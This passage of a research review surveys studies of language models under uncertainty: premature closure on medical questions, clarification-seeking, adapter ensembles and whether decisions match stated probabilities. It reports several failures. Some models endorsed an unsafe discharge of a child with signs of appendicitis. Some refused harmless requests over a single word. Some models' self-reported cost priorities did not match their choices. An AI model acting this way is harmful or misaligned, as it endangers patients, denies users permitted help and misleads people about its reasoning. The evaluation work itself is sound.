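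The similarity of the text that the runs retrieved was a simpler and better predictor of the variation, with a correlation of −0.63. After the researchers controlled for that text, the link between the variation and the model's internal state almost disappeared (0.09). Agents that read the same documents end up in similar states and do similar things, so much of what looks like a model's own decision may come from what the search tool returned.

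The agent could also settle on a wrong answer. For 62 questions, at least eight of the ten runs were correct. For another 21, at most two were correct and at least six gave the same wrong answer, so a majority vote would have been wrong on all 21. At step 4, the runs' internal states were about equally similar in both groups. Repeating a run helps when errors are independent, but it helps little when the agent reads the same misleading document every time.

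The link between similarity and steady behaviour was clear on the easy questions (−0.57) but absent on the hard ones (−0.02), where a warning would be most useful. Mehta and Datta also told the agent at step 3 to commit to a strategy. Its runs then varied 28% less than with neutral text of the same length, but not reliably less than with no added text, and its accuracy did not improve. Showing that the agents committed too early would require evidence that an agent had stopped responding to information that should have changed its course, which these results don't provide.

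### Whether language models predict from categories

The human experiments concern a more specific skill, category-based induction. *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (Han, Ransom and colleagues, 2023) gave early evidence that language models can do something similar. It compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on eleven known patterns in this kind of induction. For instance, people who learn that robins have some property expect it in sparrows more than in geese. GPT-3.5 did poorly, but GPT-4 matched people on most of the patterns that people showed.

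The main exception involved evidence that should weaken a conclusion. If flies have a property, bees may well have it too. If flies and orangutans both have it, the property is probably not specific to insects, and people tend to find the conclusion about bees less convincing. GPT-4 tended to treat the orangutans as further evidence that bees have the property.

Tests with real animals can't show whether a model reasons from the category or draws on training text about that animal. *Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using eight invented things with nonsense names, arranged in a tree with pairs inside groups of four. Things closer together in the tree shared more properties. The researchers mixed sentences that described these properties, without stating the categories, into the continued pre-training of two model families, Pythia and OLMo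 2, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

They also taught each model a new property of one member of a pair without mentioning the other. The model then gave that property a higher probability for the other member than it gave properties taught only for things outside the pair. This difference disappeared when they removed the shared properties from the training text, so that nothing indicated which things belonged together. Ordinary next-token training is therefore enough to produce category-based induction.

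The effect was stronger in models that had more pre-training before they saw the invented facts. But with the same amount of training text, it was weaker in larger models. Sobotka and colleagues suspect that larger models gain less from grouping facts because they memorise separate facts quickly. In the Pythia family, the larger models did memorise faster.

The researchers also tested what happens when a prompt contradicts what a model has learned. They trained models to group one thing with a second, then gave them prompts that grouped it with a third. As the prompt repeated its facts, the models' predictions shifted towards the new grouping. This resembles a problem with two candidate categories, but the experiment measured which grouping the predictions favoured, not whether the models weighted the two correctly. In Han and colleagues' study, the categories were never in doubt. *Bears,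 all bears, and some bears* (2026) repeats another human experiment with models that accept images, but it varies the wording of the facts ("all bears", "some bears" or just "bears") rather than the certainty of the category.

### Whether stated probabilities combine correctly

Potash's *Latent Coherence* (2026) comes closest to testing models on uncertain categories. Potash gave seven current models short records and asked several questions in separate conversations, so no answer could influence another. One item concerns reports that a textile plant will close. A newspaper says the plant will stay open. Based on its record, the newspaper has a 26% chance of being a careful source and a 74% chance of being careless. The probability of closure is 11% if the newspaper is careful and 37% if it is careless. The hedged answer is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or about 31%. A model that committed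 to "careless" would answer 37%.

Potash compared each model's direct answer with the weighted average of its answers to the other questions. The average gap was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Committing would have produced a gap of almost seven points on the newspaper item, so these two models probably don't usually commit when they state probabilities. The other five models had larger gaps.

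People in the snail experiments combined explanations much better when they had numbers instead of words like "usually". Most of these models also did well with words, at least on simple problems. When Potash described three possible faults in a pump only in words, six of the seven models had average gaps equivalent to less than three percentage points near 50%. Some models had much larger gaps on claims with several linked parts. Models that wrote more reasoning were not more consistent. Within each model, direct answers tended to be further from the truth when the gap was large.

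### A direct test

No published study appears to have given language models the children's drawings task. Potash asked for probabilities, while people in the drawings task had to choose a colour, usually after naming a child. Researchers could test models directly by listing the drawings in the Federico and Cyrus display and asking for the pattern of a new square. As with people, a model that hedges would favour "black", at 64% probability, and one that commits to Federico would favour "striped", at 57%.

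The researchers should use new names and numbers, since a model's training data may include descriptions of the original experiment. Half the prompts should swap the two patterns, as Murphy and colleagues did with people, so that a general preference for the word "black" isn't mistaken for hedging. The researchers should also include the control displays in which the second child's drawings favour neither pattern, to estimate how many apparently hedged answers are mistakes.

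The first measurement is the probability of each pattern word before the model has written anything. Researchers can read this directly from a model they run themselves. The two words must begin with different tokens. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) shows why: if one answer is 49 and another is 4, a high probability for the token "4" doesn't reveal which answer the model favours. In separate conversations, the researchers should ask who drew the square, and which pattern it would have if Federico or Cyrus had drawn it. The answers show whether an error comes from the categories, the properties or the way the model combines them.

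The second measurement is of generated text, with many sampled replies to each of three versions of the question:

- The model predicts the pattern straight away.
- It names the most likely child first, as people usually did.
- It first writes a probability for every child, which made people hedge more.

If naming a child leads the model to commit, replies that begin with "Federico" should favour stripes, even when the model gave "black" the higher probability beforehand.

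The researchers can detect commitment to one child only by grouping the replies by the child named in each. The overall share of "black" answers is not enough, because a model that samples a child with the right probabilities, then samples a pattern using only that child's squares, will also answer "black" in 64% of replies.

A model, like a person, can also reach the hedged answer by counting the black squares and ignoring the children. A second display can separate the two strategies by giving the children's probabilities, so the model doesn't have to infer them from the drawings. In this made-up example, the prompt gives a new square a 60% chance of being Federico's and a 40% chance of being Cyrus's, taking all the evidence into account.

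| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federico's 10 squares | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Cyrus's 30 squares | 0 | 12 | 18 |
| All 40 squares, ignoring the children | 12.5% | 40% | 47.5% |
| Hedged prediction | 30% | 40% | 30% |

A model would now answer red if it committed to Federico, blue if it hedged and green if it counted. It would also answer green if it picked Cyrus, so the researchers would still need to ask it which child is more likely.

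Researchers should run every test both with and without the reasoning that many current models write before they answer. Reasoning gives a model room to do the sum correctly, but it may also put one child's name into the text early. Comparing replies whose reasoning names one child first with replies whose reasoning lists both would show whether the order matters.

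## Language models that answer too soon: medical questions and ambiguous situations

Doctors use the term premature closure for settling on a diagnosis before they have enough information. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, apply the term to language models that give an answer or advice when they should have asked a question, declined, or sent the patient for urgent care. They tested five models (Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Grok 3) between November 2025 and April 2026, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

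### Exam questions without a right answer

The researchers took 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, which draws on US medical licensing exams, and 490 from AfriMed-QA, which draws on medical schools across Africa. They deleted the correct option from half the questions in each set and mixed these with the unaltered questions. They told the models to choose the best answer or abstain if no option was appropriate, but did not reveal which questions were missing the correct option.

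The models still chose an option on 55 to 81% of the 250 altered MedQA questions and 53 to 82% of the 245 altered AfriMed-QA questions. The researchers then added a safety prompt that told the models to abstain unless they were highly confident that one option was clearly correct. The table shows how often each model answered too soon with the ordinary prompt and then with the safety prompt. The last two columns are for open-ended questions.

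| Model | AfriMed-QA | MedQA | Adversarial | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82% → 66% | 81% → 65% | 59% → 51% | 25% → 19% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74% → 48% | 78% → 53% | 91% → 82% | 45% → 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% → 45% | 55% → 48% | 77% → 62% | 34% → 28% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68% → 47% | 64% → 42% | 74% → 54% | 21% → 16% |
| Grok 3 | 73% → 34% | 75% → 29% | 90% → 76% | 24% → 16% |

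Grok 3 improved most on the altered exam questions, but it also got fewer of the intact ones right. For the other four models, the safety prompt prevented many wrong answers and lowered accuracy on the intact questions by only 1.0 percentage point on average.

The models could abstain. But exam questions normally have a right answer, and a model that answers on that assumption may pick the best remaining option. It then treats the list of options as complete, like the driver who considered only boxes and crates.

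A model can also choose wrongly on this test for two different reasons. It may reach the right diagnosis, fail to find it on the list, and choose something else anyway. Or it may judge one of the remaining options correct because it lacks medical knowledge or is overconfident. Researchers could separate the two by first asking each question without any options. If the model gives the deleted answer and later chooses a different one from the list, a lack of knowledge can't explain the wrong choice.

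The test is also weak evidence of how often models would make this mistake in a clinic, where patients don't arrive with a list of four diagnoses. No doctors took the same test, so it is unclear whether people would abstain more often.

### Open-ended medical questions

Handler and colleagues also used 861 questions from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. Of these, 181 lacked important details but seemed low-risk, 180 lacked details and were potentially urgent, and 250 called for a cautious answer. The other 250 were controls that contained enough information for a direct answer.

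GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 each judged the responses, and the main results use GPT-5.4's judgements. What counted as premature closure depended on the type of question:

- For a low-risk question with missing details, it was answering directly without seeking clarification.
- For an urgent one, it was giving advice without properly directing the patient to urgent care.
- For a question that called for caution, it was answering confidently without hedging or seeking clarification.

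The five models did this on 30% of the questions on average. That figure includes control questions, where a direct answer could not count as premature closure. On the other 611 questions, the rate was about 42%. The two judges agreed fairly well (a kappa of 0.685, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement), but both were among the models tested.

The rate was 73 to 96% on the low-risk questions and 5 to 36% on the urgent ones. Some of this difference is sensible, because answering too soon usually does less harm when the problem is minor. But a question can seem low-risk only because the patient has left out a worrying detail.

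The rule for low-risk questions was also strict. One patient described recurrent hand tremors and little else. Grok 3 listed possible causes in detail, gave some interim advice and recommended seeing a doctor. The researchers present this as premature closure, although a list of possible causes is a kind of hedge. With the safety prompt, Grok 3 mentioned the causes briefly, put more emphasis on seeing a doctor, and explained when to seek emergency care. Its score on the physicians' criteria rose from 0.08 to 0.75. The second response is better mainly because it gives the patient a safe course of action whatever the cause.

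The ordinary prompt may have made the models seem worse, since it asked for "a clear, direct, and clinically appropriate response". The safety prompt also told the models to express uncertainty instead of speculating when they lacked enough information. This lowered the rate of premature closure by 4 to 8 percentage points. It did not increase needless caution on the control questions, where the models asked for clarification or referred the patient elsewhere 3.5% of the time with either prompt.

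The worst results came from 191 adversarial questions, which physicians had written to draw out unsafe answers. The average rate was 78% with the ordinary prompt and 65% with the safety prompt. One question described a five-year-old with fever and several signs of appendicitis, then told the model to write a note discharging the child with oral antibiotics. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused, but Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 endorsed the plan with both prompts, and sometimes named appendicitis as the leading diagnosis in the same response. In those responses, the model had correctly categorised the case as dangerous and followed the instruction anyway, so better estimates of uncertainty would not fix the problem.

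### Requesting tests before a diagnosis

In these tests, a model answers only once and cannot ask for more information. Doctors can order medical tests, and Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) gave 32 models the same option in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*. They wrote 20 difficult cases, nearly all of them blood cancers, and divided each into three rounds, from the first appointment to the final treatment plan. At each turn, a model could request one piece of information or commit to a diagnosis and treatment.

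The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1% overall, and the average was 56.3%. Models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the third, when the genetic results needed to choose a treatment became available. Models that obtained more information tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.69). This doesn't prove that asking for more would have raised their scores, because a more capable model may be better both at choosing tests and at interpreting them.

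In one case, a 70-year-old man had a new lump on his left ankle. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first listed seven possible causes. Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer that often affects people with HIV, was at the top, and lymphoma was sixth. The model was then told that the man was taking co-trimoxazole and valaciclovir, which protect people with weak immune systems from infections. It assumed that he had HIV, attributed his low blood counts to HIV, and stayed with Kaposi's sarcoma for the rest of the round.

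The man did not have HIV. He was taking the drugs because he had received a transplant to treat lymphoma, and the lump was the lymphoma returning. Doctors prescribe these drugs both to people with HIV and to transplant patients, so the prescription alone could not show which he was. An HIV test could have helped. A biopsy would have been a good hedged action because it is a sensible next step for either Kaposi's sarcoma or lymphoma. The case was hard, and only six models gave the correct diagnosis in the first round.

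Sonnet 4.6 gathered some evidence and misread it. In another case, Kimi K2 Thinking diagnosed septic shock caused by pneumonia without requesting any laboratory tests, and missed the patient's acute leukaemia. Its plan for treating the sepsis was appropriate, so the patient would have received the right emergency care despite the incomplete diagnosis.

Braitsch and colleagues also report that 66% of diagnoses that were not fully correct in the first round were still not fully correct in the third. They attribute this partly to anchoring, or sticking to a first impression despite new evidence. But the standard also became stricter, since "acute leukaemia" could be correct in the first round, while the third required the exact subtype and often the patient's treatment history. The share of completely wrong diagnoses fell from 17% to 12%, so the models made some use of the new information.

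### What another person meant

A medical test can often settle a diagnosis, but there may be no way to check why a friend has become distant. For *What Did They Mean?* (2026), Yuan, Han and colleagues wrote 24 short prompts about unclear situations in dating, teaching, work and friendship. In March 2025, they sent each prompt once to GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash. They concluded that only 9 of the 72 responses (12.5%) left the uncertainty unresolved.

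One prompt described a woman who laughed all evening but said goodbye without mentioning another meeting. Gemini's response treated the laughter as decisive and said there was "a strong possibility" that she was interested. When a student worried that a teacher didn't think much of them, Claude's response was that the student was "probably reading too much into it". Twenty-nine responses (40%) settled on one explanation of what had happened. Many more used words such as "maybe" but still favoured one reading throughout.

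The figure of nine is unreliable because only one researcher coded the responses and the paper's counts do not add up. All 24 Gemini responses and 23 of GPT-4o's gave advice that assumed a particular reading, and 22 of Claude's used cautious wording around a single reading. Responses with either pattern were not supposed to count as keeping the uncertainty open, so at most three responses could have qualified.

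However, the criterion for advice was probably too strict. One prompt asked whether a friend who hadn't repaid a debt had forgotten it or was avoiding the subject. Gemini suggested "a direct, but gentle, conversation", and the researchers counted this as assuming that the friendship could easily recover. But a gentle conversation is reasonable under either explanation and may reveal which one is true. It is a hedged action even if the model favours one explanation. The 40% of responses that settled on one explanation are therefore better evidence of commitment than the much larger share that gave advice.

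Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Too Much Into It?*, studied what happens when someone keeps asking about the same event. They gave eight open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, 604 short accounts of ambiguous behaviour. In the first message, the user asked for as many plausible explanations as possible. In the next three, the user said they kept replaying the event, then that they still felt unsettled, and finally that they needed a clear answer. Those three messages contained no new evidence about the other person.

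When the user had not mentioned any psychological distress, only 4.8% of the explanations in the first responses expressed high certainty. By the last turn, the models expressed more certainty and favoured explanations that were kinder to the user. Comparing the first and last turns exaggerates the change, because the first message asked for a list and the last for a clear answer. The researchers therefore also sent the final request without the earlier conversation. Responses that followed the conversation were still more certain and more reassuring than responses to the request alone.

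The user's distress may be a good reason to offer more support, but it is not evidence about why a colleague was cold. Fong and colleagues suggest that the models may treat repeated questions as a sign of dissatisfaction with an uncertain answer. The models' earlier responses also stay in the text and may influence later ones, as the sampled options did in Shkolnikov's experiment. The study by Fong and colleagues does not separate these explanations.

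### Questions with a missing detail

Some questions are unclear only because the person asking has left something out. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) wrote a full and a shortened version of each of 142 factual questions. One full question was which tribe Geronimo was a chief of, and its shortened version was "Of which tribe was this chief?" On 30 and 31 May 2026, they gave both versions to five open-weight models: gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B.

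The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on 33.7% of the shortened questions. They attempted the other 471 and got 52% of these wrong, compared with 39% of the full questions they attempted. They stated an assumption or pointed out that something was missing in only 27 of those 471 attempts (5.7%). Wrong answers to the shortened questions contained words such as "might" about as often as wrong answers to the full ones (27% and 22%), so a user could not easily tell that the model had guessed what the question was about.

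Stating an assumption takes only a few words. With "If you mean Geronimo, Apache", a reader who meant Geronimo gets the answer, and any other reader can see that it doesn't apply. The instruction to be accurate and concise may have discouraged such answers. The researchers found the 27 cases by searching for particular phrases, so they may have missed others.

This study's scoring shows how easily an evaluation can penalise a model for asking. The two raters first marked 247 replies as right or wrong, mostly wrong, although these replies only asked for clarification or declined to answer. The researchers noticed the problem before the final analysis and put these replies in a separate category. Otherwise, a model that asked which chief the user meant would usually have scored no better than one that named the wrong tribe.

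In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization Are Different Facets of Miscalibration*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing in this way. They cite earlier research in which language models were three times less likely than people to ask for clarification. They also describe the opposite error, refusing a harmless request because it contains a word like "kill". A score that counted only refusals and requests for clarification would encourage this error, so tests also need control questions like those in HealthBench.

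### Committing only when one answer beats every rival

A prompt can tell a model to abstain when it is uncertain, but the model still has to estimate its own uncertainty. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, decide whether a model should answer by checking whether several versions of it agree. They train five adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a language model's behaviour without changing its original weights, for the same model. The adapters share a training dataset but differ in their settings and in the examples sampled from it. Each adapted model produces its own probabilities for the possible answers.

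An answer's lower probability is the smallest that any adapter gives it, and its upper probability is the largest. The system applies these to every question as follows:

1. It finds the highest lower probability among all the answers.
2. It discards every answer whose upper probability is below that number.
3. If one answer is left, it commits to that answer. Otherwise it returns all the answers that are left.

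It therefore commits to an answer only when that answer's lower probability is higher than the upper probability of every other answer. In this made-up example, the adapters assign probabilities to three diagnoses for a lump like the one on the man's ankle.

| Diagnosis | Adapter 1 | Adapter 2 | Adapter 3 | Adapter 4 | Adapter 5 | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lymphoma | 70% | 62% | 75% | 66% | 35% | 35% | 75% |
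| Kaposi's sarcoma | 20% | 28% | 15% | 24% | 55% | 15% | 55% |
| Melanoma | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The highest lower probability is 35%, for lymphoma. Melanoma never gets above 10%, so the system discards it. Kaposi's sarcoma reaches 55% with adapter 5, so the system returns "lymphoma or Kaposi's sarcoma". Averaging the adapters would have given lymphoma 62% and Kaposi's sarcoma 28%, and hidden that one adapter ranked Kaposi's sarcoma first.

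Without adapter 5, the lower probability of lymphoma would be 62% and the upper probability of Kaposi's sarcoma 28%, so the system would commit to lymphoma. Adding an adapter can widen the range between an answer's lower and upper probabilities but never narrow it. For a fixed list of answers, more adapters therefore make the system more cautious or leave its decision unchanged.

Manchingal and colleagues tested this with Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. On multiple-choice questions, the system committed to an answer 73 to 91% of the time, and 89 to 98% of those answers were right. It returned 1.1 to 1.5 options on average, and these included the right one for 89 to 98% of questions. When the researchers replaced a helpful fact supplied with the question, the system committed on 65 to 71% of questions, down from 87 to 92%. The answers it still committed to remained accurate, which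 suggests it often didn't need the fact.

Free-form answers need an extra step because adapters can word the same answer differently. When one question asked what families make for Diwali, the probability of "special" as the first word ranged from 3% to 94% across adapters, largely because some were more likely to start with a capital letter. The system therefore groups complete answers that every adapter treats as equivalent, and applies the rule to the groups. All the answers to the Diwali question fell into one group whose lower probability was 78%, and the system correctly committed to it. On a set of questions about short passages, the system committed 31 to 48% of the time when given the right passage and 4 to 8% when given the wrong one.

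Running five adapters takes five times as much computation as running the model once. A more basic limitation is that the rule responds only to disagreement between adapters and ignores how uncertain each one is. If all five gave lymphoma 40%, Kaposi's sarcoma 35% and melanoma 25%, the system would commit to lymphoma, even though that answer has a 60% chance of being wrong by its own estimates.

The researchers offer a second version for cases where errors can do serious harm. It amounts to applying Chow's reject rule to the adapter that gives the answer the lowest probability. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −κ and abstaining 0, the system commits only when that lowest probability is at least κ ÷ (1 + κ). With κ at 4, the threshold is 80%, and the system would abstain on the lump even without adapter 5.

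Like the ensembles in the bird-picture tests, neither version protects against a mistake that every member shares. If the underlying model has learned to associate a pair of drugs only with HIV, all five adapters may give the same wrong diagnosis. The researchers also did not test the system on questions that lacked the right option, where all the adapters could easily choose the same wrong one.

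## Whether a model's decisions follow its stated probabilities

A language model can state a sensible probability and then make a decision that doesn't fit it, much as people in the snail experiment wrote down a one-in-three chance and then ignored it. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, looked for this in a medical screening task. They gave a model the profile of a patient from a US health survey, for example a 70-year-old man with no diabetes or high blood pressure. In one prompt they asked for the probability that the patient had chronic kidney disease, and in another they asked whether to screen the patient for it.

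### One hidden belief behind sixteen answers

Each model answered 16 prompts about each of 500 patients. Three prompts asked how likely the disease was, one as a number, one on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one as a choice of five ranges. The other 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision. One asked only whether to screen, and the rest added instructions about when screening was worthwhile.

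Smolin and Wilder assume that a single number per patient, z, lies behind all 16 answers. It represents the model's degree of belief that the patient has the disease, and each answer is a noisy reading of it. The stated probability equals z on average. For a yes-or-no decision, the formula is

log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of z

The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). The researchers fit α and β separately for each prompt and require β to be positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. The ratio of α to β determines the threshold, the belief at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely. A larger β makes the switch from "no" to "yes" sharper, as this example with a threshold of one third shows.

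| Degree of belief | Chance of "yes" if β = 1 | Chance of "yes" if β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 3% |
| 33.3% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 67% | 97% |

The researchers fitted the formula on some of the patients and tested it on others. For each test patient, they inferred z from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. Their main measure was concordance, the share of pairs of differing answers that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5.

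The most capable of the nine models scored between 0.8 and 0.95. Less capable models scored much lower because their decisions followed the inferred belief only loosely. Adding a second hidden number did not improve the predictions. For the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

The results were similar in two other tasks. One was to forecast which of two versions of a survey experiment would produce a higher average answer. The other used transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players have secret roles and try to vote out the werewolves. In one transcript, a villager called Alex must judge whether Jamie, who hasn't spoken yet, is a werewolf. Two of the six other surviving players are werewolves, so Jamie has a one in three chance of being one before anyone says anything useful.

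Smolin and Wilder also fitted a version of the formula to two tasks and used it to predict decisions in the third. Its predictions stayed very accurate for the strongest models, even when the test also worded the decision in a way that the fitting data did not include. Accuracy fell considerably for weaker models.

### Three wordings of the same choice

Twelve of the decision prompts came in matched sets of three. In one set, the first prompt says to screen if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%. The second says that missing a case is twice as bad as screening a healthy patient. If the probability of disease is p, the expected loss is 1 − p for screening and 2p for not screening, and these are equal when p is one third. The third prompt offers a bet that wins 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. Its average gain is 2p − (1 − p), which is zero when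 p is one third. If the ratio is r instead of 2, the threshold is 1 ÷ (r + 1).

A model that puts the probability at 40% should therefore say yes to all three. The last column shows a made-up model that doesn't.

| Wording | Calculation at 40% | Consistent model | Inconsistent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 33.3% | 40% is above 33.3% | Screen | Screen |
| Missed case costs twice as much | Screening costs 0.6, not screening 0.8 | Screen | Screen |
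| Bet at 2:1 | Average gain of 0.2 points | Accept | Decline |

Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent choice that was worded differently. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could justify this. It would still be a problem for a clinic, which would get different advice depending on how it phrased the question. These differences largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds they plotted, and its thresholds came closest to the instructed ones.

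The main analysis fits a separate threshold to each prompt, so a model can have high concordance without following the threshold it was given. A model that screened everyone above 15%, whatever its instructions, would be very predictable but unsuitable for a clinic that wanted a threshold of 5%.

### Information missing from the stated probability

An earlier test gave less encouraging results. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) asked models for probabilities and diagnoses in separate conversations. If the stated probability reflects all the information the model used, also knowing its diagnosis should not help predict whether the patient is ill.

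Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses it in 40 of them. If 20 of those 40 have the disease, compared with 10 of the other 60, the diagnoses contain information that the 30% figure leaves out. Yamin and colleagues found such extra information in all 16 combinations of four models and four medical tasks. On average, knowing the decision reduced the error in predicting illness by a modest amount for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, about 5 to 6%, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

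These results are compatible with each model's answers coming from a single belief. The February test uses one stated number as the belief itself, while Smolin and Wilder treat that number as a noisy measurement of the belief. A noisy measurement misses some information, so a model's decision can add information about the true outcome even if the same belief produced both the number and the decision. When Smolin and Wilder instead used the belief inferred from all 16 answers, the decisions of highly capable models added little information about the outcome.

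Some of the noise in a model's stated probabilities comes from its own reasoning. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several separate lines of reasoning about the same case, then asked for several probabilities after each one. Differences between the lines of reasoning explained about half the variation in the probabilities. A probability stated in one conversation may therefore poorly predict the model's decision in another.

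### Working out costs from choices

A model's threshold for acting also implies how it weighs missed cases against false alarms. A model that recommends screening whenever it puts the risk above one in eleven acts as if a missed case were ten times as bad as a false alarm. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to the same four models and medical tasks. The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision, so the method also estimates a penalty for deferring.

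The researchers asked each model which costs it used and compared its answer with the costs that best explained its choices. The table shows how often the model's decision matched the one implied by its stated probability and each set of costs. For the last column, they added the probability the model had given in a separate conversation to the decision prompt and estimated the costs again.

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs inferred from choices | Costs inferred after adding its probability |
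|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 100% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 87% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 73% | 95% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 85% |

The models' descriptions of their own priorities were poor guides to their behaviour. Adding the probability gave a model no new information about the patient, but the model then decided more consistently and deferred less often, and its inferred costs changed. A developer who adds a probability to a prompt to improve the model's beliefs may therefore also change how it trades off errors.

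When the researchers specified the costs in the prompt, the inferred costs usually moved in the right direction but often did not match the specified ones. They moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and in 25% with minimal reasoning.

Newer models followed stated costs better in a study of emergency triage, *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026). With reasoning on, GPT and DeepSeek models matched the requested costs closely over most of the range. GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning, but the smaller GPT-5-mini barely adjusted without reasoning. Claude Fable 5 adjusted in the right direction but too little, especially when the requested costs were extreme.

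The triage study responded to an earlier test in which the consumer service ChatGPT Health recommended emergency care in only 48% of clear emergencies. Yamin and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind the service, was good at ranking patients by urgency. Telling it that a missed emergency was five or ten times as serious as an unnecessary referral raised the share of emergencies it caught by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. The researchers could not reproduce the service itself, which missed more emergencies than a badly placed threshold alone would explain.

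### Why some models ignore the stakes

In other experiments, models barely responded to stated penalties. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models answer or decline difficult questions. A right answer earned 1 point, declining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident. The models kept answering nearly everything, although their average stated confidence on the hardest set ranged from 51% to 94%. Every model scored higher when the researchers applied the correct threshold to its stated confidence instead of letting it decide whether to answer.

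In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) found that the prompt's wording affected abstention much more than the stakes did in open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. *I-CALM* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini also responded much more to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for a wrong answer.

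Models do make some use of their confidence, however. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found that four models abstained more often on questions where they had earlier been less confident. When the researchers altered the internal activity of one of them, Gemma 3 27B, to increase its confidence, it abstained less. The researchers also told models to choose an answer, rate their confidence and compare the rating with a threshold. Abstention rose with the threshold, but Moon points out that GPT-4o still declined 47% of the questions when the threshold was 10%.

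Model capability explains part of the disagreement. Moon gave the small models the probability that an answer was correct, stated the threshold, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The models didn't have to estimate anything, and abstaining was clearly allowed, but their decisions still barely changed with the threshold. Smolin and Wilder's strongest models handled a similar comparison well, even though they had to estimate the probability themselves.

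But capability doesn't fully explain how closely a model's decisions follow its stated probabilities. Claude Fable 5 is among the most capable models in these studies, yet it responded less to stated costs than some weaker ones. Reasoning helped some models in the triage study, but in the penalty experiment DeepSeek-V3.2 followed its own stated confidence in only 12% of high-penalty cases with reasoning and 18% without.

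The tasks also differ. In kidney screening, the uncertainty is about a patient and the model chooses between two ordinary recommendations, whereas with a hard question, the uncertainty is about the model's own answer and the cautious choice is to give none. Training that rewards guessing could make models less likely to decline to answer without affecting their screening decisions. To test this, researchers could give the same models both tasks with the same probabilities and penalties.

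### Training a model to use its own probabilities

In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tried to correct these inconsistencies in six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families. Without reasoning, each model made between a quarter and half of its decisions in contradiction to the probability it gave in the same response. The probabilities also changed when the prompt included costs, even though the evidence was the same.

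The training method has three steps:

1. Ask the model for a probability five times without mentioning costs, and take the average.
2. Calculate the threshold for acting, which is the cost of an unnecessary action divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of a missed case.
3. Train the model to repeat its original probability and choose the action that the threshold implies.

One case describes a student who has failed every course so far. Unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000, so support is justified when the probability of dropout is above 100 ÷ 1,100, or about 9%. The training examples omit whether the student dropped out, so they teach the model to use its estimate consistently but don't make the estimate more accurate.

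Training reduced contradictions between models' decisions and their stated probabilities, and most of the improvement carried over to new topics. The models had more trouble with new ways of describing the payoffs. When the training data left out a whole type of description, models trained to answer without reasoning still made decisions that contradicted their stated probabilities 16 to 43% of the time.

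In a second experiment, the researchers replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant detail, such as how long the support takes to arrange. The model was supposed to state a probability, name the missing cost and make no decision. Before training, models answering directly recognised which costs were missing, if any, in 11 to 43% of cases. Training raised this to between 85 and 99.7%. The trained models were worse at deciding when both costs were present, so the researchers had them pass complete problems to a second model trained only to make decisions. For five of the six base models, this pair was the most accurate system, with 88 to 99% of responses correct.

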